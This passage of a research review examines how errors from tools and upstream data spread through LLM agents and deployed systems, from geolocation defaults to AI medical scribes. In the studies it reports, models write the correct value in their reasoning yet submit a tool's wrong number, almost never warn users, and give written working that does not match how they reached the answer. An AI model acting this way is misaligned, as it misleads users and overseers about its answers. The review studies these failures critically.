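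The last two columns count only outputs with a valid format. Outputs were better formatted when the evidence was worse, so a dashboard that tracked only formatting would have shown an improvement, even though no stage succeeded with that evidence. Every audit in a valid format detected the problem, but no escalation resolved it.

The zeros overstate the problem because a stage counted as successful only if its output had a valid format and the model's own validity judgment was positive. A model that correctly found the evidence inadequate could therefore count as a failure. The perfect detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on clean evidence, because an audit that always reported a problem would score 100%.

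The clean baseline also performed poorly, with only 17 of 60 groups succeeding at all three stages. Invalid formatting accounted for 40 of the 43 failures, and at each stage fewer than 53% of outputs had a valid format. Rahman tested one model once and did not try fetching the missing evidence or involving a person, so the results don't show that detected problems generally cannot be repaired.

### Checking traces against known values

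Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, checked traces with a program instead of a model's judgment. The tools simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail services, so the program could work out what each task required. It accepted a run only if:

- the agent called the required tools
- the calls ran with the right arguments
- any bookings or other changes were correct
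- the values in the answer matched the correct tool returns

Gurram then measured how much harm one wrong argument does. Seven models ran the same tasks with and without an error in the first tool call. To introduce the error, Gurram waited until the model had written the call, then replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points before rounding (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5).

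In the 376 pairs where the altered run called at least one tool and no call failed a format check, the error rate rose by 44.7 percentage points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This figure is a less reliable measure of cause because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change.

The traces help explain the increase. In 286 pairs, the answer was correct without the change and wrong with it. In 157 of these, the call never ran with the right argument, although the agent had written correct arguments in 152 of the 157. This is clear only because the logs record both what the agent wrote and what the program ran.

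On the same pairs, a panel of three language models that judged only the final answers found 2.5 points more errors with the wrong argument. The panel compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contains no temperature. A simple word-matching score even showed 3.2 points fewer errors with the wrong argument.

Traces can also show when a model only appears robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by just 0.6 points, but it called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. This was partly because the test software ended a run without calling the tool if the model wrote a tool call and a final answer together. The software also didn't show models the exact argument format, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

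### How often people and models agree on the failing step

Three people also labelled 100 of Gurram's traces as correct or incorrect, and they agreed closely with one another. Their majority label differed from the program's in 18 cases. Gurram checked these against the correct tool returns, which supported the program in 16 cases and the people in none. The other two were unclear. The people had used the same uninformative references as the panel, so their agreement did not show that their labels were correct.

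Finding the step where a failure began is harder than judging an answer. In *LongRCA Bench*, 294 runs had labels from more than one student. Pairs of students named the same responsible agent 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. Most disagreements about the step were large, with 38.1% of all pairs choosing steps more than 20 apart. Experts then settled the differences and removed unclear cases.

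In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced engineers mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. These figures imply that when one engineer marked a step, each of the others also marked it about 48% of the time.

In and colleagues argue that a failure can have several valid explanations. For example, one engineer may expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement could also come from carelessness. Having the same engineers label some runs twice would help separate careless labels from real differences of opinion.

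Language models may agree with one another more often than people do. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the step that caused the failure in each of 1,496 runs. All valid answers agreed in 766 runs (51%), two of three agreed in 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. These runs differ from those in the other two studies, and models can make the same mistake, so this agreement doesn't show that models are more accurate than people.

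Models did poorly against the final human labels in *LongRCA Bench*. The best method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested on all the runs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found the exact step 24.1% of the time. It named the right agent 51.1% of the time, but always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. With Kimi K3, the same method found the exact step 31.5% of the time on a smaller set of 200 runs.

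In and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by running each model three times and ranking the steps by how often it identified them as the cause of the failure. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the engineers' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs that averaged 33 steps and 0.79 on runs that averaged 8. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The researchers attribute earlier poor results to benchmarks that accept only one answer, but their own score gives partial credit, so a model can score well and still often miss the exact step.

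Judges are much more consistent about an agent's outcomes than about its behavior. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, two language models assigned the same behavior category, such as "retry loop", in 67% of runs. In 94% of the same runs, they gave the same classification of the final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

### What a trace cannot show

A trace shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. In an earlier version of the study, Gurram used the order of events to estimate that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram withdrew the figure after finding that the score for an earlier stage depended partly on whether the final answer was wrong. Many of the runs counted in the estimate had failed because the agent wrote a malformed call. The injected value appeared in only 1.9% of the answers from those runs, compared with 22.1% when the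 altered call ran without an error.

The third condition for a cascade error has a related weakness. Codex judged whether a corrected result would probably have fixed the answer, but did not rerun the analysis to check. Rerunning it with the correct table (an oracle substitution) would provide much stronger evidence.

Xu and colleagues did intervene in another way, by clearing GPT-5.4's saved variables and results once during each session. Accuracy on later requests rose slightly in sessions that had gone badly or moderately well without the reset, and fell sharply in those that had gone well. The reset may have removed wrong results from the first group and useful ones from the second. But chance could also produce some of this pattern, because unusually bad or good runs tend to be followed by more typical ones. Running the sessions a second time without a reset would show how much of the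 change is due to chance.

The reasoning a model writes in a trace may also not match how it reached the answer. For example, models in Sun and colleagues' broken-calculator experiment invented the working they showed, and an investigator who trusted it would look for an arithmetic mistake when the error came from the tool.

The same problem can affect a model used to find where a failure began. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models that name the wrong step cannot find the right one, or encode it internally but fail to express it. In the second case, their written answers understate what they can detect.

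## Errors recorded in deployed systems

When a deployed system gives a wrong answer, the person it harms usually has no trace to check. A householder or a patient sees only the final value and may not know that other programs supplied it. Two cases from before language models show this problem clearly because the upstream value in both was a pair of coordinates.

### The default location in Kansas

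The mapping company MaxMind sells a database that estimates where internet (IP) addresses are. Some addresses can be traced to a house and others only to a country. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, an excerpt from an investigation by the journalist Kashmir Hill, reports that in 2002 the company chose a single default point for every address known only to be in the United States. Instead of the coordinates of the country's geographic centre, 39.8333333, −98.585522, MaxMind used the simpler 38.0000, −97.0000. That point is nearly 250 km from the centre, in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas.

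The coordinates meant "somewhere in the United States", but people who looked up an IP address took them to mean a particular house. Four decimal places are enough to pick out a building, since 0.0001 of a degree of latitude is about 11 metres, and nothing in the coordinates marks them as a default. By 2016, more than 600 million IP addresses shared this location. FBI agents, tax collectors, police looking for runaway children and ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans who were not there came to the farm, and strangers accused its residents of fraud.

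Joyce Taylor, the owner, received the first angry call in 2011. Her tenants moved in that May, and two deputies looking for a stolen truck arrived the same week, according to Splinter's *Kansas couple who live in a 'digital hell' sue mapping company MaxMind*. For five years, neither Taylor nor the tenants knew why people kept coming. The local sheriff put up a sign telling visitors to stay away.

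Hill found the cause with the security researcher Dave Maynor, who wrote a program to count how many IP addresses shared each location in a public MaxMind database. The farm had roughly ten times as many as any other place. A single lookup could not have exposed the default. Hill and a colleague also phoned dozens of other homes with high counts, and many of the residents had never had a strange visitor, so a bad value can evidently remain in a database for years without producing a complaint.

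MaxMind's co-founder, Thomas Mather, told Hill that the company had always advertised the database as accurate to a city or ZIP code, and hadn't expected anyone to use it to look for households. MaxMind then moved the default location to a lake. The new point estimates a computer's location no better, but a police officer is less likely to believe that a suspect lives there.

### The map of Nigerian kidnappings

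In May 2014, the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight published an animated map of kidnappings in Nigeria. The data came from GDELT, a database of events and places that programs extract from news reports. When a report gives no location, GDELT uses the centre of Nigeria. FiveThirtyEight plotted these default points as the places where kidnappings happened. According to its correction, which Salon (2014) reprinted, the map therefore overrepresented that part of the country.

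According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, the result was a hot spot in Kaduna, a central state where violence rarely reached the scale seen in Borno, in the north-east.

The map also relied on a second proxy, because FiveThirtyEight counted each GDELT record as a kidnapping when it represented a media report. For 14 April 2014, when Boko Haram abducted more than 200 schoolgirls from Chibok, Borno, the database listed 151 kidnappings. The two errors could combine, since every article that mentioned the abduction without naming a place could add another kidnapping to the middle of the country.

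This mistake lasted days rather than years. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, publicly criticized the analysis on 13 May, the day it was posted, and the correction was out by 16 May. The map had shown all the default points together to readers who knew the data and the region, whereas MaxMind's users each looked up one address at a time. GDELT's own staff were less critical, and the GDELT Project's *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* had called an earlier timeline "great", although that timeline also treated reports as kidnappings.

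The articles contained no location to look up, so FiveThirtyEight would have had to leave those reports off the map.

### A missing area and an outdated label

Defaults still cause errors in newer systems. On 9 January 2025, officials in Los Angeles County drew an area on a map to warn people near the Kenneth Fire. The alert went out without that area, so the system used the boundary of the whole county in place of the missing data. Nearly 10 million people wrongly received the alert, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), and residents took it to mean that they might have to leave.

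People noticed the error immediately, and the county sent a correction within 20 minutes. According to Newsday, a congressional report found that officials had set up the alert properly but that the location was never saved in the federal alert channel. Genasys, the software supplier, suspected a network disruption and told the Los Angeles Times that it had never managed to reproduce the error (*Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*, 2025).

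According to the Long Beach Post, Genasys had failed to tell the county that the area was missing, so the error was silent for the officials. The congressional report added that a message with more detail about the location might have spared people outside the fire zone. They could have compared a place name in the text with their own location.

No language model took part in the Los Angeles alert. Early reports blamed one for a much deadlier error, apparently wrongly. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 160 people. Reuters reported that the strike was probably American. According to Just Security, the building was part of a military base until a fence separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016. A US intelligence database still labelled it as part of the base in 2026, and officers reportedly used that label to set target coordinates without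 checking recent imagery. The coordinates may have been accurate for the building, but the database's description of it was outdated.

heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to widespread early reports, a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform. The evidence is still incomplete. Reuters (2026) relied on two unnamed sources for the outdated data, and in July there were still calls for Washington to release its findings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That article also relays a CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

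### Invented text in medical transcripts

Speech recognition can produce text where there was nothing to transcribe. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. These errors occurred more often with people whose speech contained long pauses. In one recording, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people" to the transcript.

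Nobody had spoken the extra words, but a reader would assume the speaker had. The researchers could identify them because they had the audio. A doctor who reads a note a week later may have only a memory of the conversation to check it against, and another doctor who relies on the same note has no memory of the conversation.

Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press investigation of OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper. They report that Whisper invented text, including a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". According to the version of the investigation in Fortune (2024), over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in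 "decision-making contexts".

Hilke Schellmann worked on both the study and the investigation, so they are not fully independent. Nabla had tuned its version of the recognizer on medical language, so the 1% figure may not apply to it. The two sources show that the recognizer can invent text and that clinics used a product built on it, but they do not show how often invented text reached a patient's record.

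### False entries in patients' records

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports on a healthy man in his twenties in London who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening after Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, generated a false summary for his file. Annie generated the summary around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a set of medicines with doses, and it gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

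The screening service presumably took the summary as a diagnosis. The day after the man opened the letter, a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and they looked through his history together. He then requested his full records and found the entry.

An NHS representative called the case a one-off human error, saying that a staff member had caught the mistake earlier and corrected the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, since the false record required both a bad summary and a failed review. The published account doesn't establish where the bad summary came from. The address looks like placeholder text, so Annie may have correctly summarized a sample document, or it may have made everything up. Determining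 which would require seeing the input it received.

More cases came from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports four errors from a warning by Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog:

| What the test or doctor said | What the AI-written text said |
|---|---|
| "Null demyelination", meaning no such nerve damage | The patient had demyelination |
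| The name of a prescribed drug | A different drug with a similar name |
| The patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | Nothing about the prescription |
| Nothing about Prozac | The patient should continue taking Prozac |

The Next Web argues that a hallucinated fact misled nobody here and that the scribes only recorded real sentences slightly wrong. That fits the first two rows but not the last, in which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. The distinction matters for detection because a doctor can compare a garbled drug name with the prescription, but may not think to look for an instruction that nobody gave.

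Patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient who spotted a misdiagnosis because they were a healthcare professional. Another, who has a communication disability, said the AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say. Along with Whisper's trouble with long pauses, this suggests that errors may disproportionately affect people who also find it harder to get them corrected.

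Patients can't check for an AI scribe's mistakes if they don't know one was used. In a poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with a recent appointment were unaware of any AI scribe, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

### A film in a police report

In December 2025, an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, stated that a police officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had picked up the sound of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*. The software may have transcribed the audio correctly, but the program that wrote the report used the film's dialogue as an account of what happened at the scene.

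No one needed a trace to find this error. If the television had been showing a crime drama, a line about a gun could have gone into the report and looked normal. Errors that reach the news are therefore likely to be stranger and easier to catch than typical ones. The police were trying out two products, Code Four and Draft One. For *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, FOX 13 News watched Code Four write up a mock traffic stop. The report was fairly normal but still needed corrections.

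### Why case reports don't give an error rate

A report exists only if someone noticed the error and told somebody. If a system produces N notes, a share e of them are wrong, people notice a share d of the wrong ones, and they report a share r of those they notice, then

number of reports = N × e × d × r

Suppose a million notes lead to ten reports. If people notice one error in ten and report one in a hundred of those, there were 10,000 wrong notes, or 1%. If they notice half and report a fifth of those, there were only 100. The ten reports alone can't distinguish between these cases. Healthwatch England collected 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer, so these stories can show that the errors occur but can't be used to estimate e.

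Error rates from tests are easy to misread. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined the trials that a public agency had used to approve 20 AI scribes. Twelve of the scribes (60%) named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed in at least one note, and nine invented information. The 60% is a share of scribes, and because each one processed the same two simulated recordings, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes had the wrong drug. Two recordings are also far too few to represent ordinary consultations.

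Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the trials used scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer scribes may well be better, but his second point is weaker. The auditor found that doctors didn't have to confirm they had checked a note, and the London case shows that a reviewer can find an error and still file it.

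Incident databases can fail to distinguish test errors from actual harm. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), an entry partly labelled "AI generated", refers to errors in testing and "some actual use", but the auditor's counts came entirely from the simulated recordings. Counting such entries as injured patients would repeat FiveThirtyEight's mistake of counting news reports as kidnappings.

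None of these records includes a comparison without the tool. Doctors also mishear drug names and forget instructions, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. One patient told the watchdog that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. To settle the question, a clinic would have to record comparable consultations with and without a scribe and check both sets of notes against the audio.

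## Why a model copies a value it could question

Suppose a model runs a program to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, and a faulty code executor returns 7.75. The correct answer is 7.047. A rough check would expose the error, because 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610, so the answer must be only slightly above 7. If the model reports 7.75 anyway, there are five possible explanations:

- It couldn't tell that 7.75 was wrong.
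- It could tell, but it deferred to the text in its prompt.
- It deferred for a good reason, since Python is almost always right.
- It followed an instruction to use the tool.
- It had no other information to base an answer on.

These can overlap, and the right one may differ between a logarithm, a search result and a map coordinate.

### The same wrong number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong content as a tool return, in the user's message, or under a "Context" heading in the prompt. The table shows how often the models adopted it, in percent.

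| Content | As a tool return | From the user | Under a "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Code executor's output | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The source of a wrong value made a very large difference for arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of the wrong numbers from the executor and none from the user. For searches and summaries, the source made little difference, apart from a rise under the heading.

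The models did use the user's numbers. Their accuracy was about 97% when the number was correct and about 86% when they had no number. They seem to have used the user's number when it was close to their own result and rejected it otherwise, much like the policy of copying a geocoder unless it differs too much from a guess. So on most of these problems the models could tell a wrong number from a right one, at least when they did the calculation themselves.

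The instructions may have differed along with the source, so the result doesn't establish that models trust tools more than people. The executor's prompt included "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the no-tool prompt included "Solve the problem yourself". In the search version of the test, the models that got their information from the user had the no-tool prompt. If the arithmetic version also gave those models the no-tool prompt, the source and the instruction changed together. The search prompts, however, differed only in a line describing the tool, and adoption hardly changed in that version.

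To separate the effect of the source from that of the instruction, an experiment would also need to test an executor's return with the instruction to solve the problem independently, and a user's number with the instruction to use it. If adoption stayed near 40% in the first case and near 2% in the second, the source would be responsible for the difference, whereas the reverse result would mean the instruction was responsible.

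Another difference is that the model wrote the code that produced the number in the executor test, so it may have treated the number as its own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero (2026) found that presenting a model's answer as user input made the model less overconfident about it and improved calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) by up to 26%. A tool return isn't quite the model's own answer, so the finding is only an analogy.

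The instruction can't fully explain why models adopt wrong values, because it was the same for every arithmetic problem and adoption still varied a lot. Averaged over the 14 models in the main test, adoption ranged from 13% for addition to 57% for logarithms. GPT-OSS 120B adopted 21% of the wrong sums but every wrong logarithm, even though about half of those logarithms had the wrong sign and it could solve many of them without a tool. A wrong sum is obvious, but checking a logarithm takes several steps, and a model that has handed the calculation to a program may skip them.

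### What models write before they adopt an error

Some models did carry out the check and then gave the wrong answer anyway. Yang and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning attached to final answers that contained the injected error. These are the results for four models, in percent of the runs with readable reasoning:

| Model and tool | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
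|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, code executor | 87.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, code executor | 96.0 | 64.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, code executor | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, code executor | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, search | 49.9 | 17.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, search | 59.3 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, search | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, search | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

In 259 of 355 arithmetic runs, Qwen3 30B wrote the correct value in its reasoning and then submitted the executor's wrong one. Lack of an alternative cannot explain why the model copied the wrong value in those runs.

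The conflict figures are less reliable than the correct-value figures. A "conflict" could be a remark about rounding or formatting, and some models may question correct returns almost as often as incorrect ones. The conflict rate for runs with correct returns would show how much of this is routine double-checking. People who read a sample of the Qwen search traces agreed with the automatic labels 88% of the time, and in most of the disagreements, the automatic label marked a conflict where the reader saw none.

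OpenAI releases only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a doubt, so the low rates for these models don't show that they failed to detect the errors. Nearly every model also called the executor more often when its output was wrong, which suggests that the doubts weren't limited to Qwen.

The table covers only runs that ended in adoption, so it can't show how often noticing a problem kept a model from adopting an error. Qwen3 235B adopted only 19% of the plausible arithmetic errors when it reasoned at length. It may have noticed many of the other errors and rejected them.

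The models rarely told users of any doubt. Across all 14 models and every level of error in the search and arithmetic tests, 1,085 of the 25,659 answers that adopted the value they were given (4.2%) contained a warning. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote 727 of those, and it warned the user in 53% of the search answers where it adopted the value. Without this model the rate was 1.5%. The required format ended with a single line for the final answer but left room for a caveat above it. Failing to warn the user is therefore a separate failure from adopting a doubtful value.

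### What a probe can and cannot show

Written reasoning may leave out information that a model has, so Yang and colleagues also looked inside three models with probes. As a model reads text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on these lists. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

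score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the weights and b a constant. Training sets w and b so that one group gets high scores and the other gets low ones.

The researchers recorded the activations just after the first return from the executor, before the model wrote anything more. They trained a probe on these activations to distinguish runs where the executor had returned a correct number from runs where it had returned a wrong one. The models accepted the number in both groups, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting an upcoming rejection. It separated the groups almost perfectly on problems left out of training, scoring a random wrong return higher than a random correct one 99.7% of the time for Qwen3 30B, 99.3% for GPT-OSS 20B and 100.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

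This shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

The probe may have detected surface features of the altered numbers rather than their wrongness. If the model's code rounds to three decimals, a correct return is 7.047, but multiplying it by 1.1 gives 7.7517. Unless the software rounded the altered numbers too, a probe could identify them by their extra digits. It could also identify flipped signs, since the logarithms, powers and remainders in the test all had positive answers.

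*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found a similar problem with probes that detect false answers. When the researchers removed the question and gave the model only the answer, the probe's output changed a lot in some cases but hardly at all in others. Where it hardly changed, the output apparently depended on something in the answer's own text rather than on how the answer related to the question.

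Testing whether a model uses its internal trace of an error requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues tried this too. Adding a "wrong return" direction usually made the models less likely to adopt the tool's value, but it didn't reliably produce more correct answers. The probe results weaken the claim that models have no internal trace of the error, but they don't show whether the models copy the value because they defer to the tool, follow instructions or never use the trace.

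### Whether the deference is reasonable

Trusting Python over mental arithmetic is normally sensible, just as a model should often defer to a search tool that is right more often than the model is. Python's arithmetic is almost never wrong, so when the model gets a different result, the model is usually wrong. But this reasoning assumes that the model has only its average accuracy to go on. If it has calculated that 2.5⁷ is about 610, it has much stronger evidence against 7.75. Even a model that defers to Python has no good reason to stay silent, because adding a warning takes almost no effort.

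A model that defers to tools because they are usually right should defer much less to a tool with a poor record. Yang and colleagues attached reliability scores to altered search results and told six models to consider the scores. The models adopted the wrong answer 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Using the words "low" and "high" instead had a slightly larger effect, with rates of 70.3% and 74.9%. The altered results never contained the right answer, so a model that didn't already know that answer had little else to report. Even so, a model that weighed reliability carefully would have responded more strongly to the scores and labels, at least on questions it could answer from memory.

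*ClashEval* (2024) provides older evidence that heavy deference isn't the price of using good information. It gave models passages that disagreed with their own answers:

| Model | Followed the passage when only the passage was right | Followed the passage when only the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% |
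| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct passages equally well, but GPT-4o replaced its own right answer with a wrong answer from the context about twice as often.

### Context against parametric knowledge

Inverse-variance weighting, the standard way to combine two estimates, would give a passage less weight when the model is surer of its own answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found little sign of this. Its researchers gave five models a single contradictory passage without first drawing out what each model knew. Four of them followed the passage 96.7% to 100% of the time for facts they held with low certainty, and 94.0% to 98.7% of the time for those held with high certainty.

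Even an irrelevant passage can displace a model's answer. *Three Regimes* describes an earlier test in which, in more than 60% of cases, six models abandoned answers they could normally give, whether or not the passage was relevant. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory passages lowered accuracy even on tasks that needed only the model's own knowledge, although less plausible passages did less harm. This effect of plausibility fits the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which models adopted a former chancellor's name far more readily than "11".

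These findings favour deference over ignorance as the explanation, since the models had already answered many of the questions correctly. The findings don't fully rule out instruction-following. People usually put a passage in a prompt to get an answer based on it, and a model may infer this without an explicit instruction.

Interpretability researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle such conflicts. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and early work identified some that seemed to promote either the context or the model's memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles after a slight change in the conflict. Blocking one head may therefore fail to steer a model towards either source, and the effect of blocking several isn't the sum of their separate effects.

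*Three Regimes* offers a different mechanism for why context suppresses memory, in which copying heads lose the context and other components overwrite it with stored knowledge. This mechanism doesn't fit well, because both effects would make a model copy less. They could explain why a model ignores a correct passage, but not why it replaces its own correct answer with a wrong one from the context.

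### Training a model to follow its context

Developers often want a model to stay close to the documents it receives, because answers that depart from them may be invented. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes generating answers that reuse much of a passage's wording, then training a model to prefer them. One of the paper's stated questions is whether the model will then trust the context "even when it is counterfactual".

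Trusting the passages it is given helps a model when they are accurate, but the same behaviour leads it to copy errors from a faulty tool. If every passage in the training data is correct, a model that copies blindly gets the same reward as one that checks first, so training does not reinforce checking.

Whether this happens seems to depend on the model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 194 successful search runs in which every tool return was correct. Afterwards, GPT-OSS 20B adopted wrong answers 12 percentage points more often, Gemma 4 31B adopted them 6 points less often, and Qwen3 30B hardly changed. All the training runs came from Qwen3 30B, so the other two models were also learning its style, which could have affected their results in ways unrelated to trust.

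### Numbers as anchors

A number can influence an answer even when nobody presents it as evidence. Psychologists call this anchoring when a person's estimate shifts towards an arbitrary number they saw earlier. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tests for anchoring in language models by asking, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asking for the actual number.

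Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 questions, 30 of them from that set. For each, the model saw a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, which the prompt described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the two answers:

index = [ln(answer after high number) − ln(answer after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

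An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and a model that copies the number scores 1. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.946. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen3-8B's answers were typically about 2.15 times as large after the high number as after the low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which means its answers differed by about 3%. The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also changed little.

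A low index doesn't prove that a model can judge relevance, because the model may already know the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) separated these explanations by also asking about invented quantities, which no model could know. The median index was exactly 0 for real facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. According to the paper, copying the anchor may be rational when the quantity is invented, because the anchor is the only information in the prompt. People, by contrast, often have partial knowledge and give an answer partway between their own estimate and the anchor.

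Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but gave way when they were right with low confidence. In their own experiment, Owusu and colleagues preceded 100 multiple-choice questions with a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a number or a row of Xs. The number moved the average answer of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by 14% to 20% of the range of options, and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by only 2% to 6%.

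They then looked for the internal connections that carried the effect. They ran the prompt with the Xs, kept selected connections as they were, and replaced everything else with its state from the prompt with the number. Keeping a limited set of connections restored most of the model's preference for the correct option over the anchor. High and low numbers acted through nearly the same layers. An irrelevant number can therefore affect the answer through a fairly consistent set of connections, although this doesn't show that a value returned by a tool acts through the same ones.

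### Applying the explanations to the copied place centres

The coordinates Llama 70B used to draw the Gulf of Oman were correct, so it wasn't rejecting evidence that a number was wrong. It needed to distinguish a country's centre from its edge. In the parts of the models' written working that Masis and O'Connor reproduce, the problem looks different from the one in the arithmetic runs. Llama 405B wrote that Iran bounds the gulf to the north, then used the latitude of Iran's centre as the northern limit. It doesn't question that step in the published part of its working.

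The prompt encouraged this copying. Its instruction was to return a bounding box "by using a description and the center longitude and latitude of related locations", so a model that built its box from the centres was roughly following the instruction. The instruction also identified the numbers as centres, so the models had at least one reminder of what the numbers meant, although the later sentences that gave each place's coordinates did not repeat it.

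The prompt gave no sizes for the places, so a model that didn't know how far Iran extends couldn't have worked out the position of its coast from its centre. This may be most of the explanation for weaker models. Qwen 14B had an F1 of only 0.054 without coordinates, so it had little knowledge of its own to use. The explanation fits the Llama models less well. Without coordinates, Llama 70B put the gulf's northern edge at 26.75°N, less than a degree from the true limit, but with them it moved the edge to 32.65°N.

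Anchoring doesn't describe this well either. A person with partial knowledge would probably have settled between 26.75 and 32.65, but Llama 70B moved all the way to the supplied number. It behaved as models do with invented quantities, even though it had a good estimate of its own.

Masis and O'Connor suggest that the models rely too heavily on the information they receive. They link this to findings that irrelevant details distract models and that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 tend to defer to their context. The second finding is only weakly relevant, because they ran Qwen3 with reasoning switched off and the Llama models aren't reasoning models. Their results also can't distinguish overreliance from obedience, since they never told the models they could disregard the centres.

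An experiment could do this by keeping the same descriptions and changing the instruction and the information supplied. One version of the instruction would keep "by using" the centres, and the other would say that the centres are available if they help and that the model may rely on its own knowledge instead. Half of the prompts would also give each place's width and height. Every prompt would ask for written working and use correctly labelled examples. The main measure would be how many edges of the box match a supplied coordinate.

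| If the main cause is | Copying should fall when |
|---|---|
| Following the instruction | the prompt makes the centres optional |
| Missing information | the prompt includes the places' sizes |
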